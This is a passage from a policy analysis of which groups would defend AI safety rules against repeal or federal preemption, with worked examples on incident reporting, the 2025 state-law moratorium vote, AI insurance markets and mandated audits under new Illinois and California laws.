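A well-connected group could have helped most long before the election, by pressing Commerce to finish its reporting rule by the middle of 2024. Commerce took more than ten months to propose the rule. The group could have offered technical advice and lined up companies to say they could accept the rule. Thrower notes in *Trump's executive orders can make change* that executive orders are less durable than laws or regulations. To repeal a final rule, Commerce would ordinarily have had to publish a new proposal, take comments and give reasons that could stand up in court, as the government failed to do in 1983 when car insurers challenged its repeal of a safety rule. Speed mattered because a new Congress can use simple majority votes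 to strike down rules finished late in the previous Congress, and a rule first proposed in September 2024 would have been open to such a vote.

Defenders could also have gone to Congress. The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2025, and a reporting duty written into its renewal would have outlasted any executive order. They would have had to persuade Republicans, several of whom thought Biden had stretched a wartime production law too far. The argument most likely to appeal to them was national security, since the government learned from the reports which companies held the most dangerous models and how well they guarded them against foreign theft.

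The same argument might have saved part of the order after the election. Presidents can amend an order instead of revoking it, although in the manuscript's data they made substantive amendments to only 11 percent of orders. Trump's advisers could have dropped the provisions on equity and workers, which Republicans disliked most, and kept the reporting duty. The review that followed the revocation offered another chance, because officials examined the agencies' actions one by one. A trade association with a stake in a particular rule would have sent its lawyers to that review with a short list of things to save. No trade association had such a stake in the reporting duty, and the developers who knew most about its value also had to comply with it.

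## Working out who would defend a safeguard

The officials who drafted the reporting duty in Biden's order could have foreseen that it would have few defenders. To do so, they needed to list the groups it affected and ask six questions about each.

1. What does each member gain from the rule? The gain can be money, authority or protection from a loss, minus the cost of complying. A large total means little if each member's share is too small to be worth an effort.
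2. Would repeal end the gain? Companies could keep using NIST's testing guidance after Trump revoked the order behind it, so they had little reason to object.
3. When does the gain begin? It should begin before the first serious attempt at repeal, which may come with the next president. Safeguards tend to do badly here. The policy specialist Anton Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, observes that rules for future technologies impose their costs early and deliver their benefits late.
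4. Is the group already organized? An established association can send its lawyers and members into a fight within days. Older Americans took decades to become a force behind Social Security, and few safeguards will have that long.
5. Can the group lobby, sue, vote or withhold business? The answer depends partly on who holds power, as wind and solar companies found in 2025.
6. Does the gain depend on safety, or only on the rule's existence? A company that sells compliance software earns the same fee whether or not the rule prevents any accidents.

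Good answers to the first five questions mean a group will probably fight repeal. The sixth question helps predict what the group would accept in a compromise.

### A duty to report AI incidents

Suppose ten states require frontier developers to tell a state office within three days when one of their AI systems causes a serious incident, such as breaking into another company's network. The office keeps the reports confidential. The threat to this rule is a federal law that would cancel it in all ten states. The numbers in this example are invented to show the method.

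Each of five developers spends $4 million a year to comply. Forty cyber-defense firms could use the reports but can't see them. Each of the ten state offices has a budget of $1.5 million. The public avoids $500 million of harm a year, or about $1.50 for each of 330 million people.

The table gives each group 0, 1 or 2 points on each of the first five questions. A group's overall score is its lowest score on any of them, because strength on one question seldom makes up for a zero on another. For example, the public has all the votes, but hardly anyone will change their vote over $1.50.

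| Group | Gain per member | Ended by repeal | Timing | Organization | Means | Overall | Does the gain depend on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | They have no gain |
| Cyber-defense firms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | They have no gain |
| State officials | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Partly |
| The public | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Cyber-defense firms, if they receive the reports | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Mostly |

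While the reports stay confidential, state officials are the rule's only defenders, and not very strong ones, since $1.5 million is a tiny part of a state's budget and a governor might give it up for something bigger. The developers, who are organized and have the means to fight, would fight the rule.

Now suppose the states have the office remove the company's name from each report and pass the technical details to vetted cyber-defense firms within a week of receiving it. The firms learn how the AI system got in and can protect their customers against the same method. If this is worth $2 million a year to each firm, the forty firms together gain $80 million a year, four times what the rule costs the developers. The firms' overall score rises from 0 to 1, and the rule has defenders in business as well as in government.

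The firms would still be less formidable than the developers. Each has half as much at stake, and because there are forty of them, some will leave the lobbying to others. Some developers might also keep sharing reports voluntarily after repeal, giving the firms less reason to fight it. Sharing could also harden the developers' opposition, because a leaked report might embarrass a company or help an attacker. Letting developers see one another's reports would offset some of that opposition.

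The result depends heavily on the $2 million figure. State officials could test it before passing the law by asking firms what they would pay for access. If the firms would pay almost nothing, they probably wouldn't lobby for the rule.

The firms also have an interest in only part of the rule. They would object if the reports became too late or vague to use. But they might have nothing to sell based on a report that a model had misled its testers, so legislators could drop such incidents from the rule without losing the firms' support.

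### Capture

Capture occurs when a rule or its enforcer is bent to serve the regulated industry or another private interest. A well-known case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which sheltered the big airlines. The airlines look like ideal defenders on the first five questions, since each gained a lot, would lose it on repeal, and already had lobbyists. The problem appears on the sixth question, because the airlines gained from keeping rivals out, whether or not passengers got anything in return.

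One way to answer the sixth question is to imagine that the rule stays in force but stops preventing harm. A group that would lose nothing from this change may defend the rule even if it doesn't work, or help make it ineffective. Another is to imagine a cheaper method that provides the same safety without the group's services. If the group would oppose that method, it is probably protecting its income.

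In the incident-reporting example, the state offices would keep their budgets even if nobody read the reports. The cyber-defense firms would complain about useless reports, but they could also lobby for vetting requirements so strict that no new firm could qualify.

Large developers attract the most suspicion. A company with billions in revenue can absorb a $4 million cost that might bankrupt a start-up, so it may support a rule because the rule hurts smaller rivals. Leicht notes that critics called extensive testing requirements regulatory capture when the requirements matched what leading developers wanted. The accusation isn't always fair, since a company can believe in a rule that also helps it. One check is whether the company backs provisions that burden only itself, such as giving outside inspectors access to its models.

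A group that only needs the rule to exist can still help prevent repeal, but it shouldn't control how the rule works. The rule also needs a group that would lose something if the rule stopped working and has enough information to notice.

### The moratorium vote of July 2025

On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. The provision was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Forty days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

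Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had tied the moratorium to federal grants because a budget bill can contain only budget matters. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) recounts how this backfired. The bill offered $500 million for AI projects, but opponents warned that states could also lose their shares of an existing $42 billion broadband program if they kept regulating AI, so state officials now had money at stake as well as authority.

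State officials quickly objected to the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress in May, and 260 state legislators followed in June, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats (MacKenzie, *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*). The Senate Commerce Committee counted seventeen Republican governors who also opposed it (*Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs, published a joint letter on behalf of states, cities and counties.

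Child-safety groups campaigned alongside parents whose children had died after being harmed online. One was Megan Garcia, who had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes her warning that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity."

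Musicians had their own law to protect, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. The Human Artistry Campaign (2025), a coalition of more than 180 organizations, wrote to the Senate to oppose the moratorium. So did Songwriters of North America (2025), which said that state law was the only immediate way for many of its members to fight the unauthorized use of their work.

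Some conservatives also campaigned against big technology companies. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* describes how the activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's podcast to urge listeners to call their senators.

Most of these people had little to do with frontier safety:

| Group | What it stood to lose | Stake in frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Laws they enforce, for example against deepfakes | Slight |
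| Governors and state legislators | The power to make state law, and perhaps broadband money | Indirect, since they wanted to keep the power to regulate any kind of AI |
| Child-safety groups and parents | Rules on chatbots and other products children use | Slight |
| Musicians and record companies | The ELVIS Act and similar laws | None |
| AI safety groups | The chance to pass state laws on frontier models | Direct |

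The safety groups included Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead one of the joint letters. But no state yet had a law in force aimed at the dangers of frontier models, so nobody had begun to benefit from one. Someone applying the six questions would have predicted a strong defense of the laws on voices, children and deepfakes, and a weak defense of frontier safety.

The last weekend of negotiations nearly proved this. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican opponent, agreed to a compromise from Cruz that shortened the moratorium to five years and listed laws on child safety and artists' likenesses as exempt. States would still have been unable to regulate AI models themselves, according to News From The States.

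But the exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so a court would probably have found its burden disproportionate. The next day, more than 130 organizations made the same objection in a letter to the Senate. According to IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, the letter seems to have changed Blackburn's mind. When Cruz would not remove the burden wording, she abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision.

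The 99 votes therefore make the coalition look stronger than it was. Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and even he voted to remove the moratorium once she withdrew her support. If he had written a clean exemption for children and musicians, Blackburn might have kept her word, and states would have lost the power to pass frontier safety laws for five years.

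Senators could also strike the moratorium without voting against the rest of the bill, a choice House Republicans did not have with the clean-energy credits. The Republican governors could say they supported the president's bill while asking for one provision to be removed.

Blackburn's change of mind may have hurt her in Congress. According to IAPP, it frustrated leaders in both chambers' commerce committees and made her own federal bills on children and artists less likely to pass.

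### The December 2025 order

The White House tried again in November, this time through a defense bill that Congress had to pass. Thirty-six attorneys general objected, citing scams, deepfakes and harm to children and older people, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, also opposed the plan, Bloomberg Government reported in *Republican governors criticize Trump push to ban state AI rules*. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

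On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so this one puts pressure on the states instead. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department must list the laws that conflict with national policy and withhold some broadband money from states that have them.

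The order also asks the president's advisers to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the proposal must exempt state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. The list does not include laws on frontier safety or artists' voices. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* points out that the child-safety exemption applies only to the proposed legislation, so the task force can still challenge child-safety laws.

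The Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI regulations in January 2026. In a memo, the department said that states were regulating interstate commerce unconstitutionally or contradicting federal rules (CBS News, *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). In April it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, 2026).

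The allies of 2025 faced a harder test in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Such regulation was the part of state law that mattered most for frontier safety and least to musicians. Even so, 203 legislators from 42 states opposed the bill, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). That was down from 260 the year before.

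State legislators gain authority from being able to regulate, whatever the subject, so they had a reason to resist even a narrow ban on state regulation. They might defend a useless state law just as firmly, but they look like better allies against preemption for frontier safety than groups that care about only one kind of law.

In November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force under the pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats had just won the House, so the legislators were not the only reason for the proposal.

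### Borrowing other groups' support

Because they have few supporters of their own, some safety advocates conclude that they should attach their proposals to causes that already have organized supporters. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, notes that people tell pollsters they favor safety rules but rank the subject far below their other concerns. When he wrote in early 2025, neither party had made it part of its platform. Building a constituency from nothing could take decades, while child-safety groups can already bring many parents to lobby a senator.

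Leicht nevertheless advises against seeking quick wins through coalitions of convenience, such as those with established industries that fear for jobs or environmentalists who oppose data centers. He thinks the safety movement would inherit its allies' enemies and be blamed for the least popular rules its allies support. In his 2024 essay, he gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed that year. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill, which let critics portray it as a way for workers to slow down AI.

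The moratorium fight gives Leicht some support. Cruz blamed his defeat on California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups," and ignored the Republican officials who had opposed him. But the attack didn't work, because it wasn't believable against a coalition broad enough to include both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

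Such a broad alliance is easier to form against a bill than for one. Musicians and parents could oppose the moratorium for their own reasons without agreeing on anything else. To pass a frontier safety law, they would have to put effort into a problem most of them had never worked on. Opponents could also offer each group what it wanted in return for dropping the rest, as Cruz did with Blackburn.

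Safety groups may make trades too. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said during the fight that there was room to debate preempting some state laws as part of a federal framework. Unlike Cruz's compromise, such a trade would at least give frontier safety something in exchange.

Allies' interests can also broaden. Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026) reports that four nonprofits sued five frontier developers in November 2026 to stop them from developing more advanced models. Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) suggests that the plaintiffs include Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, and Public Citizen, a consumer group. Both had opposed the moratorium in 2025 in a letter mostly about harm to children. Although one lawsuit is weak evidence of a lasting commitment, it is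 more than musicians have done for frontier safety.

A designer can make it harder for allies to settle separately. The incident-reporting duty could cover chatbots that harm children as well as AI systems that break into networks, and one office could handle both. Child-safety groups would then have a reason to defend the office and its budget. Legislators could still shorten the list of incidents, so the designer should ask each ally beforehand which exemptions it would accept. If a child-safety group would accept a law covering only chatbots, opponents of the frontier rules will eventually offer it one.

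## Insurers as defenders of safety practices

An insurer that covers accidents caused by an AI model has a more direct stake in frontier safety than musicians or parents did, because it loses money when the model does harm. Insurers also have lawyers, lobbyists and long experience with the state governments that regulate them. If they covered frontier developers on a large scale, they could use their contracts to keep some safety practices in place, whatever a new president did. They might also fight for laws that reduced their claims.

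Five things have to hold before that happens:

1. Someone can make the developer pay for harm. A company that never expects to pay has no reason to buy cover. Insurance "likely will not work without liability," according to the comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).
2. The developer buys cover from an outsider. It may not bother if a disaster would bankrupt it anyway, since it can't lose more than it owns. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends compulsory insurance partly for this reason. A large company may also use a "captive," a subsidiary that insures its own parent, and then no independent insurer need have money at risk.
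3. The insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one and charge them differently.
4. The insurer makes cover depend on precautions and checks that the developer takes them. This is hard to keep up if a rival insurer skips the inspections and charges less.
5. A law would reduce claims in a way the insurer's contracts can't. For example, a law binds developers who buy their cover elsewhere. But it must reduce claims as well as harm, and the two can differ. If nobody could prove who caused an accident, preventing it would save the insurer nothing.

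Even then the gain may not last, since competition tends to bring premiums down once claims fall.

### Car insurers and the passive-restraint rule

The best evidence that insurers will defend a safety rule comes from American car regulation. In 1967 the Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required seat belts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to "passive restraints," airbags and automatic seat belts that protect people without requiring them to do anything. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in charge, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

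The passive-restraint requirement changed repeatedly even before Ronald Reagan became president. For a time, carmakers could instead install a device that stopped a car from starting until the front seat belts were fastened. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the department from requiring it. In 1976 the transportation secretary suspended the passive-restraint requirement because he expected the public to resist it. The next secretary reinstated it within months, to take effect first for large cars in the 1982 model year. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices in the rule's history.

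In October 1981, with carmakers in financial trouble, NHTSA rescinded the requirement ten months before it would have taken effect. The agency had expected carmakers to install airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but they now planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent. Owners could detach most of those belts and leave them off. NHTSA said it could no longer be confident that the rule would save many lives, and estimated that it would cost about $1 billion.

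State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, and the National Association of Independent Insurers went to court to overturn the rescission. The list of parties in the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982) shows that individual motorists and a car owners' group joined them. New York's insurance superintendent intervened, and consumer groups, pediatricians and the United Auto Workers filed briefs against the rescission. But the lawyers who argued for overturning it represented the insurers.

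The appeals court ruled against the agency in June 1982, and the Supreme Court did so a year later. White wrote for the Court that an agency that repeals a safety rule must give a reasoned explanation. All nine justices faulted NHTSA for ignoring the obvious alternative of requiring airbags if detachable belts were the problem. Four of them thought the agency had dealt adequately with the belts. William Rehnquist, writing for those four, added that a change of administration was a reasonable basis for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits.

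Insurers wanted airbags because they paid for many of the injuries that airbags would prevent. State Farm covered so many drivers that its own savings could justify a lawsuit, even though its competitors would share the benefits, much as Olson's theory of small groups predicts.

The same claims allowed the insurers to sue. A party suing the federal government generally needs "standing," meaning it must show that the government's action caused it a concrete injury that a court can remedy. People who wanted to restore Biden's AI order would have struggled to show this, but car insurers could point to the extra claims they would pay. NHTSA had helped their case by reporting, as recently as July 1980, that automatic protection in all cars would save 9,000 more lives a year. The safety law also expressly let courts review an order revoking a standard.

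The victory was incomplete because the Court sent the matter back to the agency, which could rescind the rule again if it found better reasons. Instead, the department issued a new version in 1984, with a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986, according to briefs by the U.S. Department of Justice. State Farm challenged that version too and lost. Carmakers had gained several more years without the requirement.

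An AI insurer could copy State Farm only if the government had first issued a final regulation, and Commerce never finalized its reporting rule. The insurer would also need good evidence that repeal would increase its claims. Car insurers had decades of crash data, and engineers had already tested two kinds of restraint on the road.

### Insuring a rare disaster

Car crashes are common, and one crash seldom causes another, so an insurer can predict its yearly claims costs quite well. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model might be very rare and very expensive, which makes it hard to insure even when the average cost looks manageable.

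Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected claims are $100 million a year. But the insurer must be able to pay the whole $10 billion in the year the accident happens, so its investors have to tie up nearly that much capital. If they want an extra 5 percent a year for putting it at risk, the premium comes to about $570 million, nearly six times the expected claims.

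Unrelated risks are far cheaper to insure than risks that can cause losses all at once. If a hundred companies each had an independent 1 percent chance of a $100 million loss in a given year, the expected claims would be $100 million, and an insurer with $500 million could pay every claim in all but about one year in 2,000. But if all hundred companies ran the same AI model, one flaw could make them all claim at once, and the insurer would need $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, has said that insurers could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 connected claims (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*).

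The need for capital also weakens the reward for making an accident less likely. If the developer halved the chance of the $10 billion accident, expected claims would fall by $50 million, but the insurer would still need enough capital to cover the whole loss. The premium would drop by only about 8 percent, unless investors accepted a lower return. Halving the size of the accident would halve the premium. An insurer might therefore care more about rules that limit the damage from an accident, such as a duty to be able to shut a model down quickly, than about rules that reduce the chance of one.

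Nuclear power ran into this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a reactor accident at a price utilities could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains. Each operator now carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second fund. Any further compensation depends on the federal government.

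Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits nuclear insurers with inspecting plants, rating their safety and helping to accredit operators. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that there would be about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. This proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Critical safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%. It is hard to say how much insurers contributed to this decline, because federal regulators and the industry also tightened their practices after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

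The Price-Anderson Act has kept its political support, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it, most recently to 2065. Its cap on liability is probably one reason, since reactor owners would lose that protection if Congress dropped the law. A similar bargain might persuade frontier AI developers to defend compulsory insurance, but someone else would have to bear any accident costs above the cap.

In July 2026, 37 authors from insurance firms, AI developers and research groups sketched an AI version of the US nuclear insurance scheme, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports these figures and points out a weakness in the comparison. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, and an accident at one is a single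 event in one place. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies, and Congress would have to define in advance which of these losses counted as one catastrophe.

### The AI market in 2025 and 2026

So far, many insurers have tried to avoid AI risk. Older business policies often cover AI losses only because they don't exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation. Two others are narrower. W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, went further. The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes its exclusion as "absolute" because it applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI by anyone.

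By April 2026 state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI losses, according to reporting cited by CSIS. By mid-year insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). These numbers overstate how far insurers have withdrawn AI cover, because few policies have dropped it yet. AIG, one of the insurers that filed, says it adopts the standard forms automatically and has no current plans to use the exclusion.

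Insurance brokers have begun to object to AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Meanwhile, the Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

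A few specialists sell AI cover, but in small amounts. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million for each customer, while Munich Re and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) each offer up to $50 million. Frontier developers want much more. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) reports that a person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case.

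Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the filing, quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, it also warned that it may be unable to buy any cover for some AI liabilities. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to stress their risks, but insurers say much the same. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth."

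With policies this small, insurers have little reason to defend a law meant to prevent catastrophes. If a $50 million policy has a 1 percent yearly chance of paying out in full, its expected claims are $500,000 a year. A rule that halved the risk would save the insurer $250,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for much of a lawsuit against the federal government. On a $300 million policy the saving would be $1.5 million a year, probably shared among several insurers, which is still far less than State Farm had at stake.

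Specialist insurers have a larger stake in everyday failures, such as chatbots that invent discounts or agents that leak customers' data, and they have begun to set conditions for covering them. One of them, AIUC, requires its customers to be certified under AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became one of AIUC's named customers in February 2026.

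The AIUC-1 standard rests on private contracts, so no president can revoke it. However, AIUC's customers can drop it as soon as their own clients stop asking for insurance. AIUC writes the standard and sells the insurance, so it would profit from a law requiring AIUC-1 and would have reason to resist a cheaper alternative.

Insurance might also help enforce voluntary promises. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suggested this after developers agreed with the White House in September 2026 to strengthen their internal controls. If a company's staff reported a safety problem, he wrote, its insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives personally. This would give executives a reason to fix problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

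### What cyber insurance did for security

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the general case for insurers as regulators. They point out in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that rules require information, and that government officials do not generally have better information than anyone else and are not paid for results. Insurers collect detailed records of what goes wrong. Competition also gives them a motive to reduce risk that government lacks, according to a summary of the argument in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews.

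Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who also study insurance law, think this is overstated. They accept that insurers take steps against moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. But limiting a problem that insurance creates is a much smaller achievement than replacing safety regulation.

Cyber insurance is the closest test for AI. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to work out how to expand the market. The hope was that insurers would learn which defenses worked and reward the companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that the market grew, but insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could establish that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security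 seldom paid less. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

Some insurers made matters worse. Trout, who is more hopeful about insurance, concedes that after a breach, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company. This was meant to avoid creating evidence of negligence, but it also kept the company from learning what had gone wrong.

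Trout answers that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He adds that even crude pricing does some good, because a company that takes on more risky business pays more. Trout works for AIUC, though he completed the research before joining. Schwarcz also has a stake, since the cyber study supports the position he had already taken with Abraham.

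The login requirement is the best evidence that underwriting improved security, but it came late, and neither essay compares breaches at insured companies with breaches at similar uninsured ones. Insurers can probably spread a simple precaution once they know it works, but they are much less likely to discover which precautions work for a technology that changes every few months.

This counts against insurers as regulators more than as political allies. An insurer that can't tell careful companies from careless ones still gains from a law that makes all of them more careful, and may want the law more because its own contracts have failed to do so. Car insurers were in a similar position. They sold policies to drivers and had no contracts that could make carmakers install airbags, so they needed the government to require them.

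### What insurers lobby for

Insurers have often supported safety laws. They paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbag mandates, and Trout expects insurers covering catastrophic AI risks would likewise press for stricter regulation. But insurers could also reduce claims by pressing for laws that make it harder for victims to sue or that limit what victims can recover.

Insurers have worked hard at the second approach. In 1975 California capped awards for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases at $250,000, and insurers spent decades defending that cap and seeking others like it. The trade group that sued alongside State Farm in 1981 later became part of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which campaigns against what it calls "legal system abuse." Cyber insurers have repeatedly asked the federal government to pay for catastrophic losses.

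An AI insurer might therefore defend a testing requirement while opposing a bill that let more victims sue developers. It wouldn't want to eliminate liability, because developers would then have no reason to buy its policies. It would probably prefer liability that was certain but limited, as in nuclear power. Trout recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would be liable for catastrophes even if they weren't negligent, but only up to a limit.

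Insurers are most likely to defend rules that give them information they can't get themselves. The July 2026 proposal from insurers and developers called for a national database of AI incidents, in which reporting would be voluntary and companies would not be named. Schwarcz and Wolff also want better incident data but would make reporting compulsory, partly because insurers may avoid collecting details that plaintiffs could use against their customers.

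Insurers might therefore join the cyber-defense firms in defending an incident-reporting duty if the state shared its reports with them too. In return, they would probably ask the state to keep those reports out of court, and the duty would then lose some support among victims and their lawyers.

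## Auditors and verification organizations

An auditor's stake in a safeguard is simpler than an insurer's. If a law requires AI developers to hire outside auditors every year, repealing it would end the income auditors earn from that work.

The law also creates a group that will defend it. Auditing firms hire people who can test models and read safety plans, and they develop methods with few other uses. They then have staff to pay and common interests to protect, so they form associations and talk to legislators. Some get involved before a law passes. In April 2025, BABL AI, which sells audits of AI systems, announced its support for a California bill on AI auditors (Werner 2025).

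Whether such firms become useful defenders depends on five choices in the law:

- Who pays. If the developer pays the auditor directly, the auditor has a reason to please it. Payment from a common fund weakens that reason.
- Who picks the auditor. A developer that can change auditors every year can drop a strict one. It can also drop one that lobbies against it.
- Who licenses the auditor. A license can keep out incompetent firms, and it also protects the firms that hold one from competition.
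- What the auditor may see. An auditor who sees only published documents can check little more than a journalist could.
- What follows a bad report. If nothing does, developers have no reason to care about the result, and neither do the customers and insurers who might otherwise have used it.

### Illinois and California

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also supported it. Audit firms can't have contributed much to the vote, since hardly any existed.

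The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and that took in more than $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

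Each developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks only whether the company follows that framework and the law's disclosure rules. A company with a weak framework could pass easily. If the auditor finds violations, the developer may still release its models, though the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the larger fine is at most 0.6 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue.

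One clause in the Illinois law directly helps auditors. It will let developers comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits at least as strict. Developers therefore can't avoid the audits by choosing a federal scheme that doesn't require any, though Congress could still override the whole Illinois law.

California took the opposite course and regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Legislators had repeatedly tried to require audits but usually removed the requirement before the bill passed, as with SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models. A July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), quotes the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, who called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. This objection is hard to overcome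 because few firms will invest in auditing until someone has to buy audits.

SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, deal with the supply of auditors and verification organizations. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations," private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. An approved organization may charge the companies it assesses, but only at market rates, and the fee may not depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

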